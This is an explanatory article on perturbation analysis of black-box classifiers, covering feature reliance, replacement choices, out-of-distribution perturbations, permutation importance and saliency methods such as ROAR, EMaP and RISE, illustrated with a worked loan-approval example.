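# Perturbation analysis of opaque classifiers: key features, central cases and decision boundaries

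## What an opaque classifier is and what perturbation asks of it

Perturbation analysis is a way of studying a decision-making system without needing to know its inner workings. An investigator changes part of an input and compares the system's outputs for the original and changed versions. People therefore use the method on systems whose workings are secret or too complex to follow.

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and the name of that class is the label. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", and mail programs use them to separate spam from other mail. With a program that estimates house prices, almost any change to the input will move the estimate a little. Perturbing a classifier's input gives a yes-or-no result, because the label either changes or stays the same, but this hides any effect too weak to change the label.

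A feature is a part of the input that an investigator can vary, such as a field on a form, a patch of pixels in a photograph or a word in a sentence. The investigator partly chooses how to divide the input. For example, a classifier may calculate with single pixels while the investigator changes whole patches, because patches mean something to a person.

A classifier usually computes a number for each class, called the score, and uses these scores to choose the label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from hostile queries, uses the common notation, in which $f_y(x)$ is the score of input $x$ for class $y$ and the label is the class with the highest score, $\arg\max_y f_y(x)$.

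A classifier is opaque, or a "black box", when someone can feed it inputs and observe its outputs but cannot see or understand what happens in between. Sometimes the reason is commercial secrecy. A neural network can be opaque even with full access, because what it has learned is spread across a great many numerical weights, and an engineer can inspect them all and still not know why the network rejected an application.

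### A loan classifier with six features

In an invented example, a lender's classifier takes six yes/no features: whether the applicant has a steady job, has savings, has no missed payments, has lived at one address for a long time, owns a home, and has a phone contract. The investigator does not know the classifier's rule, which is to approve anyone with at least three yeses among the first five features. The phone contract has no effect.

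The same rule can be written with scores. The score for "approve" is the number of yeses among the first five features, and the score for "refuse" is the number of noes. The classifier outputs the label with the higher score, and there are no ties because five is odd. The lender's interface returns only the label.

| Feature | Original applicant | Perturbed applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | yes | yes |
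| Savings | yes | **no** |
| No missed payments | yes | yes |
| Long at one address | no | no |
| Owns home | no | no |
| Phone contract | yes | yes |
| *Label returned* | *approve* | *refuse* |

Submitting the applicant's original data to the classifier is a query. Changing savings from yes to no is a perturbation, and a second query shows its effect. The classifier's internal scores change from 3–2 for approval to 3–2 against, but the investigator sees only the change in label.

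This shows only that savings made the difference between approval and refusal for this applicant, with the other five answers unchanged. The lender's rule is still unknown, because a lender that considered only savings would have returned the same two labels.

The size of a perturbation needs a measure too. For yes/no features the simplest is the Hamming distance, the number of features in which two inputs differ:

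$$d_H(x, x') = \text{the number of positions } i \text{ at which } x_i \neq x'_i$$

The two applicants in the table are at Hamming distance 1. With six features there are 64 possible applicants. Each has 6 others at distance 1, 15 at distance 2, and one at distance 6, the applicant with every answer reversed.

Hamming distance is easy to compute but rather crude, because it counts the changed fields and ignores the size and importance of each change. Losing a steady job and cancelling a phone contract each count as one. If the form recorded income in pounds, a rise of one pound and a rise of fifty thousand would also each count as one, so investigators use other measures for numerical features.

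### Working with queries alone

Classifier interfaces differ in how much they reveal. *Label Forensics* (2025) examines a text classifier that returns only a label for each query, with no scores and no access to its parameters, which is about the least information an investigator can have. Every query must also be a natural-language sentence, so the investigator can't change a single field, such as savings on a form, and instead uses a separate language model to produce varied sentences.

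An interface that returns scores gives more information per query than one that returns only labels, because a score can change when the label does not. But with enough queries, an investigator can recover much of the information missing from a label-only interface. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes two such results. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that repeated queries can reconstruct or approximate a model even when the interface reveals only the predicted class. Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered hidden scores from language models through a setting that lets users add a chosen amount to a particular word's score. The smallest amount that moves the word into first place shows the gap between its original score and the top score, and a binary search (halving the remaining range at each step) finds that amount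 quickly.

People who audit AI systems still debate whether queries are enough for a serious inspection. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare query access with two richer kinds. White-box access opens the system's weights and internal activity to the auditor, and outside-the-box access covers its code, documentation and training data. They conclude that both allow substantially more scrutiny than queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is compatible with that conclusion, since it treats query access as the minimum an auditor should have. It gives good reasons for wanting query access, which lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen and works whatever the system's internal design.

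The same paper says the results of such audits are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. This holds for the inputs the auditor submitted, provided the company deploys the version the auditor tested, but the auditor is extrapolating for all other inputs.

Perturbation adds to plain querying a way of choosing the queries. A lender's archive may well hold no two applicants who differ only in savings, but an investigator with query access can create such a pair at will. Comparing the results is then an experiment, whereas the archive would have allowed only a search for correlations.

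### Two questions

By perturbing inputs, an investigator can try to find out which features the classifier's output depends on and how much a given case must change before the classifier assigns it to a different class.

Perturbation analysis identifies the key features, the ones on which the classifier relies heavily. It also sorts cases into three kinds. A case is central if no perturbation tried changes its label, a boundary case if a small perturbation changes it, and a penumbra case if only larger ones do.

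Many of the same experiments serve both purposes. Their results can be recorded in a grid with a row for each applicant and a column for each feature, where a mark means that changing that one feature changes that applicant's label. The savings column then shows how often a change in savings changes a decision, and each row shows how easily that applicant's label changes. A regulator worried about discrimination will mostly care about the columns, while someone refused a loan will want to see their own row. The grid leaves out changes to several features at once, and without those a penumbra case and a central case can look identical.

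### From the credit clerk to the kitbag

Alan Dix, a researcher in human–computer interaction, put these two uses of perturbation side by side in a list of techniques he drafted in 2017. He had raised the problem behind the list in a talk at a workshop in York in October 1991. He published the talk as a book chapter, *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques* (Dix, 1992), when lenders were already using neural networks to vet applicants for credit.

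Dix considered how this affected the clerk who takes the angry phone calls. Without some understanding of the decision, the clerk can only answer "because the computer says so". Dix thought the clerk needs to know which factors mattered in the particular case, though not the complete reasoning. If the clerk could say that the problem was a period of mortgage arrears, the client could at least reply that the letters had been going to the wrong address.

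Dix also worried about discrimination. Some British credit companies had blacklisted the addresses of people who defaulted, so the next occupants could be refused loans because of a stranger's debts. The practice caused public controversy and was officially condemned. Dix argued that critics could not have attacked it if a neural network had done the blacklisting, because nobody could have pointed to the rule. Withholding sensitive information from a network would not help either. A recruitment system that never receives an applicant's race or sex can still use something closely related to it, and British courts were already dealing with this kind of indirect discrimination by human employers.

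Dix has since written that, to his knowledge, this was the first paper to highlight gender, ethnic and socio-economic bias in black-box machine learning, though such a claim is hard to check. The chapter does not contain a perturbation technique. Dix remarked that people can usually understand a neural network only "at an empirical level", but he did not say what the empirical work would involve. The blacklisting case shows how it might be done, since anyone allowed to submit the same application twice, with two different addresses, would have had a fair chance of detecting the practice without seeing a rule.

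The techniques came a quarter of a century later, in Dix's *An AIX Kitbag* ("AIX" stood for AI explainability). This 2017 discussion document, lightly revised in May 2018, lists ways of making machine learning easier to understand. Its black-box techniques treat the learned system as entirely inscrutable and use it as an oracle that one can query with any input.

Dix's BB2 technique identifies key features. The investigator changes individual features, systematically or at random, or marks them as missing if the classifier can handle missing values, and observes how the results change. In Dix's example from vision research, scrambling patches of an image produces a map of the regions that matter to the classification. Such a map can show that a classifier depends on the wrong thing. Dix mentions an old story in the field about a neural network that seemed to tell American tanks from Russian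 ones but was actually distinguishing sunny weather from dull.

BB3 sorts cases by generating a large number of examples, perturbing each one, and classing it as central, boundary or penumbra according to what it takes to change its label. Hamming distance or another suitable measure separates small perturbations from large ones. Dix thought people could look at the sorted examples to get a feel for the classes, and a second, more readable learning program could train on them.

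Dix says at the start that others already use some of the techniques in some form, and that some are speculative. He describes each technique in a paragraph or two, but reports no trials and gives no figure for how small a perturbation should be. He later put the list online, where *Black-Box Techniques* repeats BB2 and BB3 almost word for word.

Dix makes a fuller case for the approach in *Sufficient Reason*, the notes of a keynote he gave in Belfast in July 2018. He compares the investigator to police who cannot simply question a suspect and have to work out motives from behaviour. An algorithm may be easier to investigate, he says, because one can run experiments on it. He also claims that where small changes to the inputs produce a large change in the output, those inputs are "clearly critical in the internal process". The experiment shows that they are critical to the output, but Dix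 is inferring that they are critical in the internal process, which is more doubtful.

The keynote also gives an example in which finding a key feature doesn't explain why the classifier uses it. Dix imagines a building firm that takes on a thousand people for two months, half of them women, and measures their productivity. The firm removes gender from their CVs and trains a hiring system on the rest. The resulting rule favours people who took science and technology subjects at school. Those subjects are of little use for heavy lifting, but in Britain more boys than girls take them, so they act as a stand-in for gender, which is a crude predictor of strength. Perturbing the school subjects on a CV would show that the output depends on them, but explaining why requires knowledge of British schools that querying the classifier can't provide. For an engineering job, the same dependence might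 be reasonable.

The second edition of Dix's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a chapter on explainable AI, and its online glossary has an entry for *perturbation techniques*. The entry defines them as making small changes to a model's inputs and tracking the effect on its output, and recommends them especially for explaining a single decision. This definition is narrower than BB3, which also needs large changes because small ones cannot distinguish a central case from a penumbra case.

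The clerk's problem reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, in the same year. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), named after the firm that made the assessment, the Court held that such a customer must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. For the perturbed applicant in the table, that would mean a sentence such as "with savings, you would have been approved".

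## Ways of changing a feature

A yes-or-no feature, such as savings on a loan form, is easy to change because each answer has only one alternative. Most features require more decisions. To test whether an image classifier relies on the sky in a photograph, an investigator has to choose how much sky to alter at a time and whether to paint it black, blur it or replace it with sky from another picture. Dix's kitbag leaves these choices to the investigator, and they can change the result.

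### The unit

Changing a single pixel usually reveals little about an image classifier, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Working pixel by pixel also takes a lot of computation. In *EMaP*, Vu, Mai and Thai (2025) tested LIME, a widely used explanation program, on small pictures of digits and clothes. With 1,000 perturbations per picture, LIME marked a lot of irrelevant background as important, and they thought it would need far more perturbations to do well.

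Changing an image in patches takes fewer queries than changing single pixels, but a patch that covers part of a dog's ear and part of a fence gives one result for both. In text, the natural unit is the word. Deleting "not" from "not worth the money" reverses the meaning, while deleting "worth" makes the phrase ungrammatical, which may itself affect a language model's output.

A unit can also be a property spread over the whole input, such as the texture of an image. No group of pixels contains only the texture. The investigator therefore needs an operation that weakens texture everywhere without changing anything else, and such an operation is hard to find.

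### The replacement

Most classifiers need a value in every field, so an investigator can't simply remove a feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that simulate removing features, and showed that three choices define each method: how it removes a feature, which output it examines, and how it summarizes the results for each feature.

The first choice, how to remove features, matters most here. When the investigator keeps the features $S$ and removes the rest, $\bar{S}$, a removal rule turns the classifier $f$ into a function $F(x_S)$ that gives an output for the kept features alone. Covert and colleagues require that $F$ agree with $f$ when nothing is removed, and that $F$ not depend on the original values of removed features.

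The loan applicant from the earlier example had a steady job, savings and no missed payments, and the classifier approved them by a single point. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Suppose that 60% of all applicants have savings, and that among applicants who match this one in the other five answers the figure is 90%. Removing savings then has these effects:

| What replaces the savings answer | Average output | Drop from 1 |
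|---|---|---|
| Zero, coded as "no" | 0 | 1 |
| A default value, here the commonest answer ("yes") | 1 | 0 |
| A uniform draw from the possible answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The answer of a random applicant | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The answer of a random applicant who matches on the other features | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Any answer except the applicant's own | 0 | 1 |

So savings can look decisive or irrelevant for the same applicant and the same classifier. The fourth row is what statisticians call a marginal draw, and the fifth is a conditional draw:

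$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})] \qquad\qquad F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Marginal and conditional replacement both average the classifier's output over many replacement values. Marginal replacement draws these values without regard to the features that are kept, while conditional replacement draws them only from cases with the same values for the kept features. When several features are replaced at once, each marginal draw copies all their values from one case. A further variant takes each feature's value from a different case.

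The last row of the table fails the second condition. It changes the answer to "no" for an applicant with savings and to "yes" for one without, so the original answer still determines the output. LIME treats tabular data this way, and Covert and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully remove the feature. They say the same of blurring part of an image, since a large object such as a mountain remains visible. But the last row is the right test for finding out what would happen if the answer were different, as in the example of the perturbed applicant.

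Another weakness of fixed values is that they don't change a case that already has them. An investigator learns nothing by setting savings to "no" for an applicant who has none. Vu and colleagues encountered this problem with a version of LIME that multiplied pixel values by random numbers. The black background had the value zero, so it never changed and always received zero importance.

The remaining rules in the framework require more than entering inputs and reading the classifier's outputs. Some fill a gap in an image by extending the neighbouring pixels or by using a generative model to produce plausible content. Others train a second model to imitate the classifier when features are missing, or follow every branch wherever a decision tree tests the missing feature, which requires access to the tree. The last two have to be carried out by whoever builds the classifier. They are training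 it with blanks, so that it learns to treat a blank as missing information, and training a separate classifier for each set of features. Dix's suggestion of marking a feature as missing works properly only if the builder has done something like this, because otherwise the classifier handles a blank as an unusual input.

### Size and order

A small change keeps the input close to a real one but may be too weak to affect the label. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into squares and shuffled them. A standard version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, kept 83% of its original accuracy with a coarse grid and 28% with a finer one. Anyone who tried only the coarse grid would have thought the arrangement of the parts did not matter much.

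The investigator can also choose changes systematically or at random. Changing each feature alone takes one query per feature, six for the loan form, but misses effects that appear only when two features change together. Trying every combination takes $2^d$ queries for $d$ yes/no features. That is manageable for the loan form but far too many for an image, so many methods test a random sample of combinations. Random replacement values also add noise. With 100 random draws for savings in the fourth row of the table, the estimate of 0.6 would typically be off by about 0.05.

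### Impossible applicants

The main objection to these methods is that a perturbed input may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's response to it may then be a poor guide to how it treats the inputs it normally handles. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give an example in which random shuffling produces records of retired children.

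Shuffling is the usual way to make marginal draws. The investigator takes one column of a table and deals its values out again at random. Suppose a lender has five applicants, in a country where nobody starts work before sixteen:

| Age | Years in work | Years in work after a shuffle | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 31 | no |
| 30 | 11 | 2 | yes |
| 40 | 22 | 42 | no |
| 50 | 31 | 22 | yes |
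| 60 | 42 | 11 | yes |

The shuffle has given the twenty-year-old a 31-year career, which is impossible. Any other shuffle that moves the values would have the same problem, because it would give someone a longer career than their own, and with these figures a longer career is always impossible.

Suppose one classifier approves anyone with at least 20 years in work, and another approves anyone aged 35 or over. They agree on all five real applicants. The shuffle changes two of the first classifier's decisions and none of the second's, so it correctly identifies the one that uses years in work. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a general result from Verdinelli and Wasserman that a standard measure based on unrestricted shuffling is zero exactly when the model doesn't depend on the feature. Impossible records are therefore quite good for showing whether a classifier uses a feature.

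They are much worse at showing how much it matters. Both classifiers in the example follow simple rules everywhere, but a trained classifier has no data to determine its answer for a twenty-year-old with 31 years of work. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines this problem in random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. When two features are strongly correlated, the real data lie along the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled points fill the whole square. Much of the importance score then comes from regions where the forest is extrapolating, so the score overstates the importance of correlated features.

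### Three replies and what they cost

One solution is to draw the replacement value conditionally, so that it fits the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues, building on earlier work, describe a method that predicts the feature from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. For the five applicants, the best-fitting line is years in work = age − 18.4, and every error is either +0.4 or −0.6. Shuffling the errors changes nobody's years in work by more than one, so every record stays possible.

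But now none of the first classifier's decisions change, even though it uses only years in work. The conditional test measures only the information that years in work adds to age, which here is almost nothing. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that, in general, switching to conditional shuffling changes what the result means and can, at worst, break the method. An auditor looking for a forbidden input should probably prefer the unrestricted shuffle. The conditional shuffle suits someone who wants to know how much information a field contributes among real applicants.

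Conditional draws are also hard to make. In a simulated pair of features with a correlation of 0.95, shuffling the errors still put some points outside the possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues fixed this by first transforming each feature to follow a normal distribution. Their method guarantees that the new points follow the original distribution if the transformed features are jointly normal.

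A second reply is to train the classifier on changed images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a procedure for this, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It tests saliency methods, which produce a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classification. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls, which should be a long way if the map is good.

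The best evidence for the objection comes from a control experiment with ResNet-50, which correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. The altered images still held plenty of information, so the original network's drop in accuracy can't measure how much was lost. With retraining, many popular saliency methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

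After retraining, the network under test is no longer the one the investigator asked about. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that ROAR can miss a feature when another carries the same information. If the lender blanked out years in work and retrained, the new classifier could use age instead and lose no accuracy, even if the old one had ignored age. An outsider with only query access can't retrain the classifier.

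Retraining did not settle the question of replacement values either. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies that found problems with ROAR's use of a fixed value. One of these studies proposed ROAD as an alternative. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores from both ROAR and ROAD.

The third reply, EMaP, concerns the direction of the change. It assumes that real data lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, and Vu and colleagues argue for moving at right angles to that surface rather than along it. In their example, the points form a C. Steps along the curve near its two tips can close the gap and turn the C into a ring, while steps at right angles leave the gap open. Vu and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps and data lying in a flat subspace, the worst-case distortion of the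 distances between points is greater for steps along the surface than for steps at right angles to it.

EMaP first learns a map from the data to two or three dimensions. It then fits a flat approximation to the surface around the case in question and around a sample of other cases. Finally it draws random noise, subtracts the part that lies along the flat approximation, and adds the rest to the input:

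$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{noise} - \text{Proj}(\text{noise})$$

Vu and colleagues tested LIME on four sets of product reviews for which they knew which words the classifier used. LIME identified those words more accurately with EMaP's perturbations than with its own. EMaP's inputs were also harder to detect. This matters because Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could train a detector to recognize an investigator's artificial queries and send them to a harmless second model, while using the biased model for real customers.

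On the image sets, EMaP took about four minutes to set up and then roughly twice as long as LIME per explanation. Its main limitation, according to Vu and colleagues, is that it needs a good low-dimensional map, which is hard to get for complex data. It also suits only small changes, and a yes/no field can't be changed by a small amount. The image experiments used noise with a radius of 0.0001 on pixel values between 0 and 1. After a change that small, a classifier that returned only labels would almost always give the same label.

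### Texture or shape

A long dispute about image classifiers shows how much results can depend on the kind of change. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, classify mainly by texture, while people go by shape. They used software to make cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and recorded which of the two objects each network or person named.

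Burgert and colleagues object to the images and to the human test. The texture often contained bits of outline, so it carried some shape information. It also filled the background, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

Their own experiment weakened one cue at a time and put nothing in conflict with it. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and altered them in four ways: shuffling on a coarse grid to disrupt overall shape, shuffling on a finer grid to disrupt local shape, smoothing to reduce texture, and conversion to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The figures give the percentage of original accuracy that each kept:

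| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained with images and text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The gap between the two ResNet-50s, which differ only in training, supports part of this. The comparison between shape and texture is weaker evidence because the two cues were not reduced equally. By their measurements, the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape information and all of the texture, while the smoothing left 52% of the texture. A stronger filter might have lowered the networks' performance more, but it would also have damaged the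 shapes. They acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue, and that shuffling adds block edges that could themselves confuse a network.

The two experiments also measure different things. A cue conflict shows which cue determines the classification when the two indicate different classes, while suppression shows how much accuracy depends on a cue being available. A network could classify by texture in a conflict and still be fairly accurate when texture is suppressed, so the 2025 results don't rule out that the 2019 networks classified by texture.

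### When the tests disagree

Researchers also use perturbation to check explanations produced by other methods. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps for a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed the patches that each saliency method ranked highest and averaged the classifier's confidence over the whole process. A lower average means a better map. They ran the test with four kinds of removal: black patches, white patches, patches at the image's minimum intensity, and "attention masking", which makes the network skip the patch.

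The two best methods did change places. With black patches, Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.346 and Grad-CAM 0.347, while at minimum intensity Grad-CAM led by 0.323 to 0.327. Those gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty around each score, so they are weak support for the claim that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The replacement had a larger effect on the gap between good maps and random ones. With black patches, a random order scored 0.355, barely worse than the best methods. With attention masking, it scored 0.512, against 0.336 for both leaders. An investigator who used only black patches could easily have concluded that none of the maps was worth much. However, attention masking requires access to the network's internals. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the test cases.

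Changing the test can affect the results as much as changing the replacement. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compared the saliency maps of two brain-tumour classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with extra training to make its maps more consistent. The second classifier scored better when the important pixels were restored to a blank image (0.78 against 0.73), but the first scored better when they were deleted from the full image (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better). Removing whole regions gave both a score of 0.57. The differences are no bigger than the variation between groups of patients, so they may be partly noise.

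Even without noise, common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has both a job and savings, or both a home and a long-standing address, and an applicant has all four. One explanation of the approval names the job and the savings. It passes the test of sufficiency, because the applicant would be approved with only those two, but it fails the test of necessity, because the home and address would be enough without them. Another explanation names the job and the home. It passes the test of necessity, because the lender would refuse the applicant if both were removed, but it fails the test of sufficiency, because the lender would also refuse an applicant who had only those two.

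Neither test is wrong, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever picks one must justify it by the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the letter American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons for the decision. They find that the law and the letter's purpose determine some of the choices in such a test but not others.

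## Measuring which features a classifier relies on

Writing a letter that gives the principal reasons for a refusal requires ranking the features by some measure of reliance. Reliance is the degree to which a classifier's output depends on a feature when that feature is changed in a stated way. The definition includes the way of changing the feature because the same savings answer scored anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on what replaced it.

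*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses "reliance" rather than the more common "importance", which statisticians also use for a feature's connection with the real outcome. That connection can differ from the feature's effect on a classifier. For example, savings might predict repayment very well but have no effect on a classifier that ignores them.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can matter overall but not in a particular case, or the other way round. For example, the lender's rule approves anyone with at least three yeses among the first five answers. Savings were decisive for the applicant with exactly three yeses, but they make no difference for someone with all five.

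### Reversing one answer at a time

The simplest procedure takes an applicant, reverses one answer, and records whether the label changes. Repeating this over $N$ applicants gives the reliance on feature $i$ across all of them:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{(i)})\right]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is applicant $x$ with answer $i$ reversed, and the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree.

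Savings change the decision only when exactly two of the other four answers that count are yes, because savings then raise the total from two to the required three. Four answers can be filled in 16 ways, and 6 of them have exactly two yeses. So savings decide 6/16 of all cases, or 37.5%, which is 24 of the 64 possible applicants. The same is true of each of the other four features in the rule. The phone contract never changes the decision, so the classifier's reliance on it is 0.

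The figure of 37.5% hides a lot of variation between applicants:

| Yeses among the first five | Applicants | Single changes that alter the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 12 | none |
| 2 | 20 | any of the three noes |
| 3 | 20 | any of the three yeses |
| 4 or 5 | 12 | none |

It also treats every possible applicant as equally common. If 80% of real applicants answered yes to each question, independently of their other answers, the chance of an even split among four answers would be $6 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2$, or about 15%. Fewer applicants would be near the decision boundary, even though the lender's rule is the same. Reliance across many cases therefore depends on the population as well as the classifier, and an auditor who reports one number should say whose applications were used to calculate it.

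The investigator can get exact results for the loan form with 64 queries, but would take a random sample for a longer form. With a random sample of 400 applicants, an estimate of 37.5% would typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points.

Testing single changes can work poorly, as Ribeiro and colleagues found when they compared several procedures on classifiers whose rules they could read. One procedure removed words from a product review one at a time, each time choosing the word whose removal most lowered the predicted class's score. It did badly on decision trees because removing a single word often had no effect.

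### Shuffling a column

Income has no opposite, so an investigator can't reverse it, but shuffling works for any kind of feature. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman introduced a shuffling measure for random forests, now known as permutation importance. The investigator first measures the classifier's error rate on a set of cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers who did or didn't repay. The investigator then shuffles one feature's values among the cases, runs them all again, and sees how much the error rate rises.

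Fisher and colleagues turned this into a measure for any model, which they call model reliance:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

The denominator is the ordinary expected error. The numerator is the expected error when the feature's value comes from another case chosen at random and everything else stays the same. A ratio of 1 means scrambling the feature adds no error, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the error.

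Suppose all 64 kinds of applicant are equally common, and the lender's decision turns out wrong for 10% of each kind. A savings answer borrowed from a random applicant differs from the original half the time, and a different answer changes the decision 37.5% of the time. So scrambling savings changes 18.75% of decisions. Nine in ten of those were right and become wrong, while the rest were wrong and become right:

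$$e_{\text{switch}} = 0.8125 \times 0.1 + 0.1875 \times 0.9 = 0.25$$

Model reliance on savings is then 0.25/0.10 = 2.5, and on the phone contract it is 1.

The ratio can change even when the rule and its use of savings stay the same. If the lender's decisions were wrong only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 4.4. For a classifier that made no errors, it would be undefined. Fisher and colleagues note that most of their results still hold if one subtracts the two errors instead of dividing them. The difference is 0.15 in the original example and 0.17 with the 5% error rate, which seems a fairer picture.

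Breiman shuffled a feature's values among the cases once. Fisher and colleagues combine each case with the feature's value from every other case, so the result doesn't depend on a particular shuffle. This takes $n(n-1)$ evaluations of the model, or 999,000 for a thousand borrowers. They also give a version that takes only a thousand, which splits the cases into two halves and swaps the feature's values between them. Their method works on an opaque model because it shuffles the input to the whole model, whereas Breiman's original method shuffled the inputs of each tree in the forest separately and so required access to the trees.

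Because the score counts errors, it can miss a feature that the classifier uses without becoming more accurate. A lender might refuse everyone whose surname begins with certain letters, in a country where surnames have no connection with repayment or with the other answers. Shuffling the surnames would change many decisions but leave the error rate about the same, because the refusals would be just as arbitrary as before. Model reliance would therefore be about 1. So the guarantee mentioned earlier, that a standard shuffling measure is zero only for an unused feature, can't hold for every score of this kind. Someone looking for discrimination should instead count changed decisions, which doesn't require known outcomes.

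Values below 1 are also possible, because a classifier that treats a feature as a good sign when it is really a bad one will make fewer errors once the feature is scrambled.

Fisher and colleagues also tried to measure how much COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores criminal defendants for the risk of reoffending, relies on race and sex. They could not query the program, but they had public records from Broward County that included its scores. They searched a broad class of models for all those that predicted the scores nearly as well as a reference model, and found the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among them. If at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, then COMPAS's reliance lies in that range. They concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins are probably not the dominant factors in the score. COMPAS may still rely on them to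 some extent, and nobody outside the company can check the assumption that puts its reliance within the range.

### Hiding random parts

Shuffling a column makes little sense for photographs, because the same pixel can show a dog's nose in one and sky in another. An investigator can instead use a method that psychologists first used on people, which is to hide random parts of one photograph thousands of times and work out which parts were visible when the classifier's answer stayed the same.

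A human observer is an opaque classifier, because an experimenter can record the observer's answers but can't see how the observer reached them. In one kind of experiment, the experimenter adds random visual noise to a picture on each trial and asks whether it contains, say, a face. The average noise on "yes" trials minus the average noise on "no" trials is a *classification image*. It shows which light and dark spots made the observer more likely to answer "yes".

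Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, used holes instead of noise. Their observers saw faces through a mask with small, randomly placed openings and judged, for example, the person's sex or whether the face had an expression. For each place in the picture, the experimenter calculates the proportion of correct answers among the trials in which that place was visible. Places with a high proportion are the ones the observer used. For the same faces, these places depended on the question. The mouth mattered most for judging expression, while the eyes mattered for judging sex.

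In *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information*, Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin applied the method to three tasks, the third of which was identity. They valued it because it avoids direct questions about memories that nobody can observe. The method also doesn't require an observer who can talk. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) tried it on pigeons, which used some of the same features as people.

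Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, applied much the same calculation to image classifiers, without citing the psychologists. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to a little more than the size of the picture (224 × 224 pixels), blending the edges of the cells, and crop it at a random offset. This is the mask.
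3. Multiply the picture by the mask, so that the "off" areas go black, and record the classifier's score for the class in question.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks, then average the masks, weighting each one by its score.

In symbols, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ in picture $I$ is the expected score over all masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible, and the investigator estimates it from $N$ masks:

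$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right] \approx \frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda) + \dots + s_N M_N(\lambda)}{pN}$$

Here $I \odot M$ is the picture multiplied by the mask, $s_i$ is the classifier's score under mask $M_i$, and $p$ is the average visibility of a pixel, which is one half.

The grid is coarse because switching single pixels on and off would create far too many possible masks to sample well, and because scattered black pixels can themselves substantially change a classifier's score.

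If each answer on the loan form is hidden half the time and a hidden answer counts as "no", the lender approves the applicant with a job, savings and no missed payments only when all three of those yeses stay visible, which happens one time in eight. The chance of approval rises to one in four when the job is visible, but stays at one in eight when the phone contract is visible, because the lender ignores it. A feature that the classifier ignores therefore gets the average score over all the masks, not zero, so a RISE map is meaningful only as a comparison between parts of the picture.

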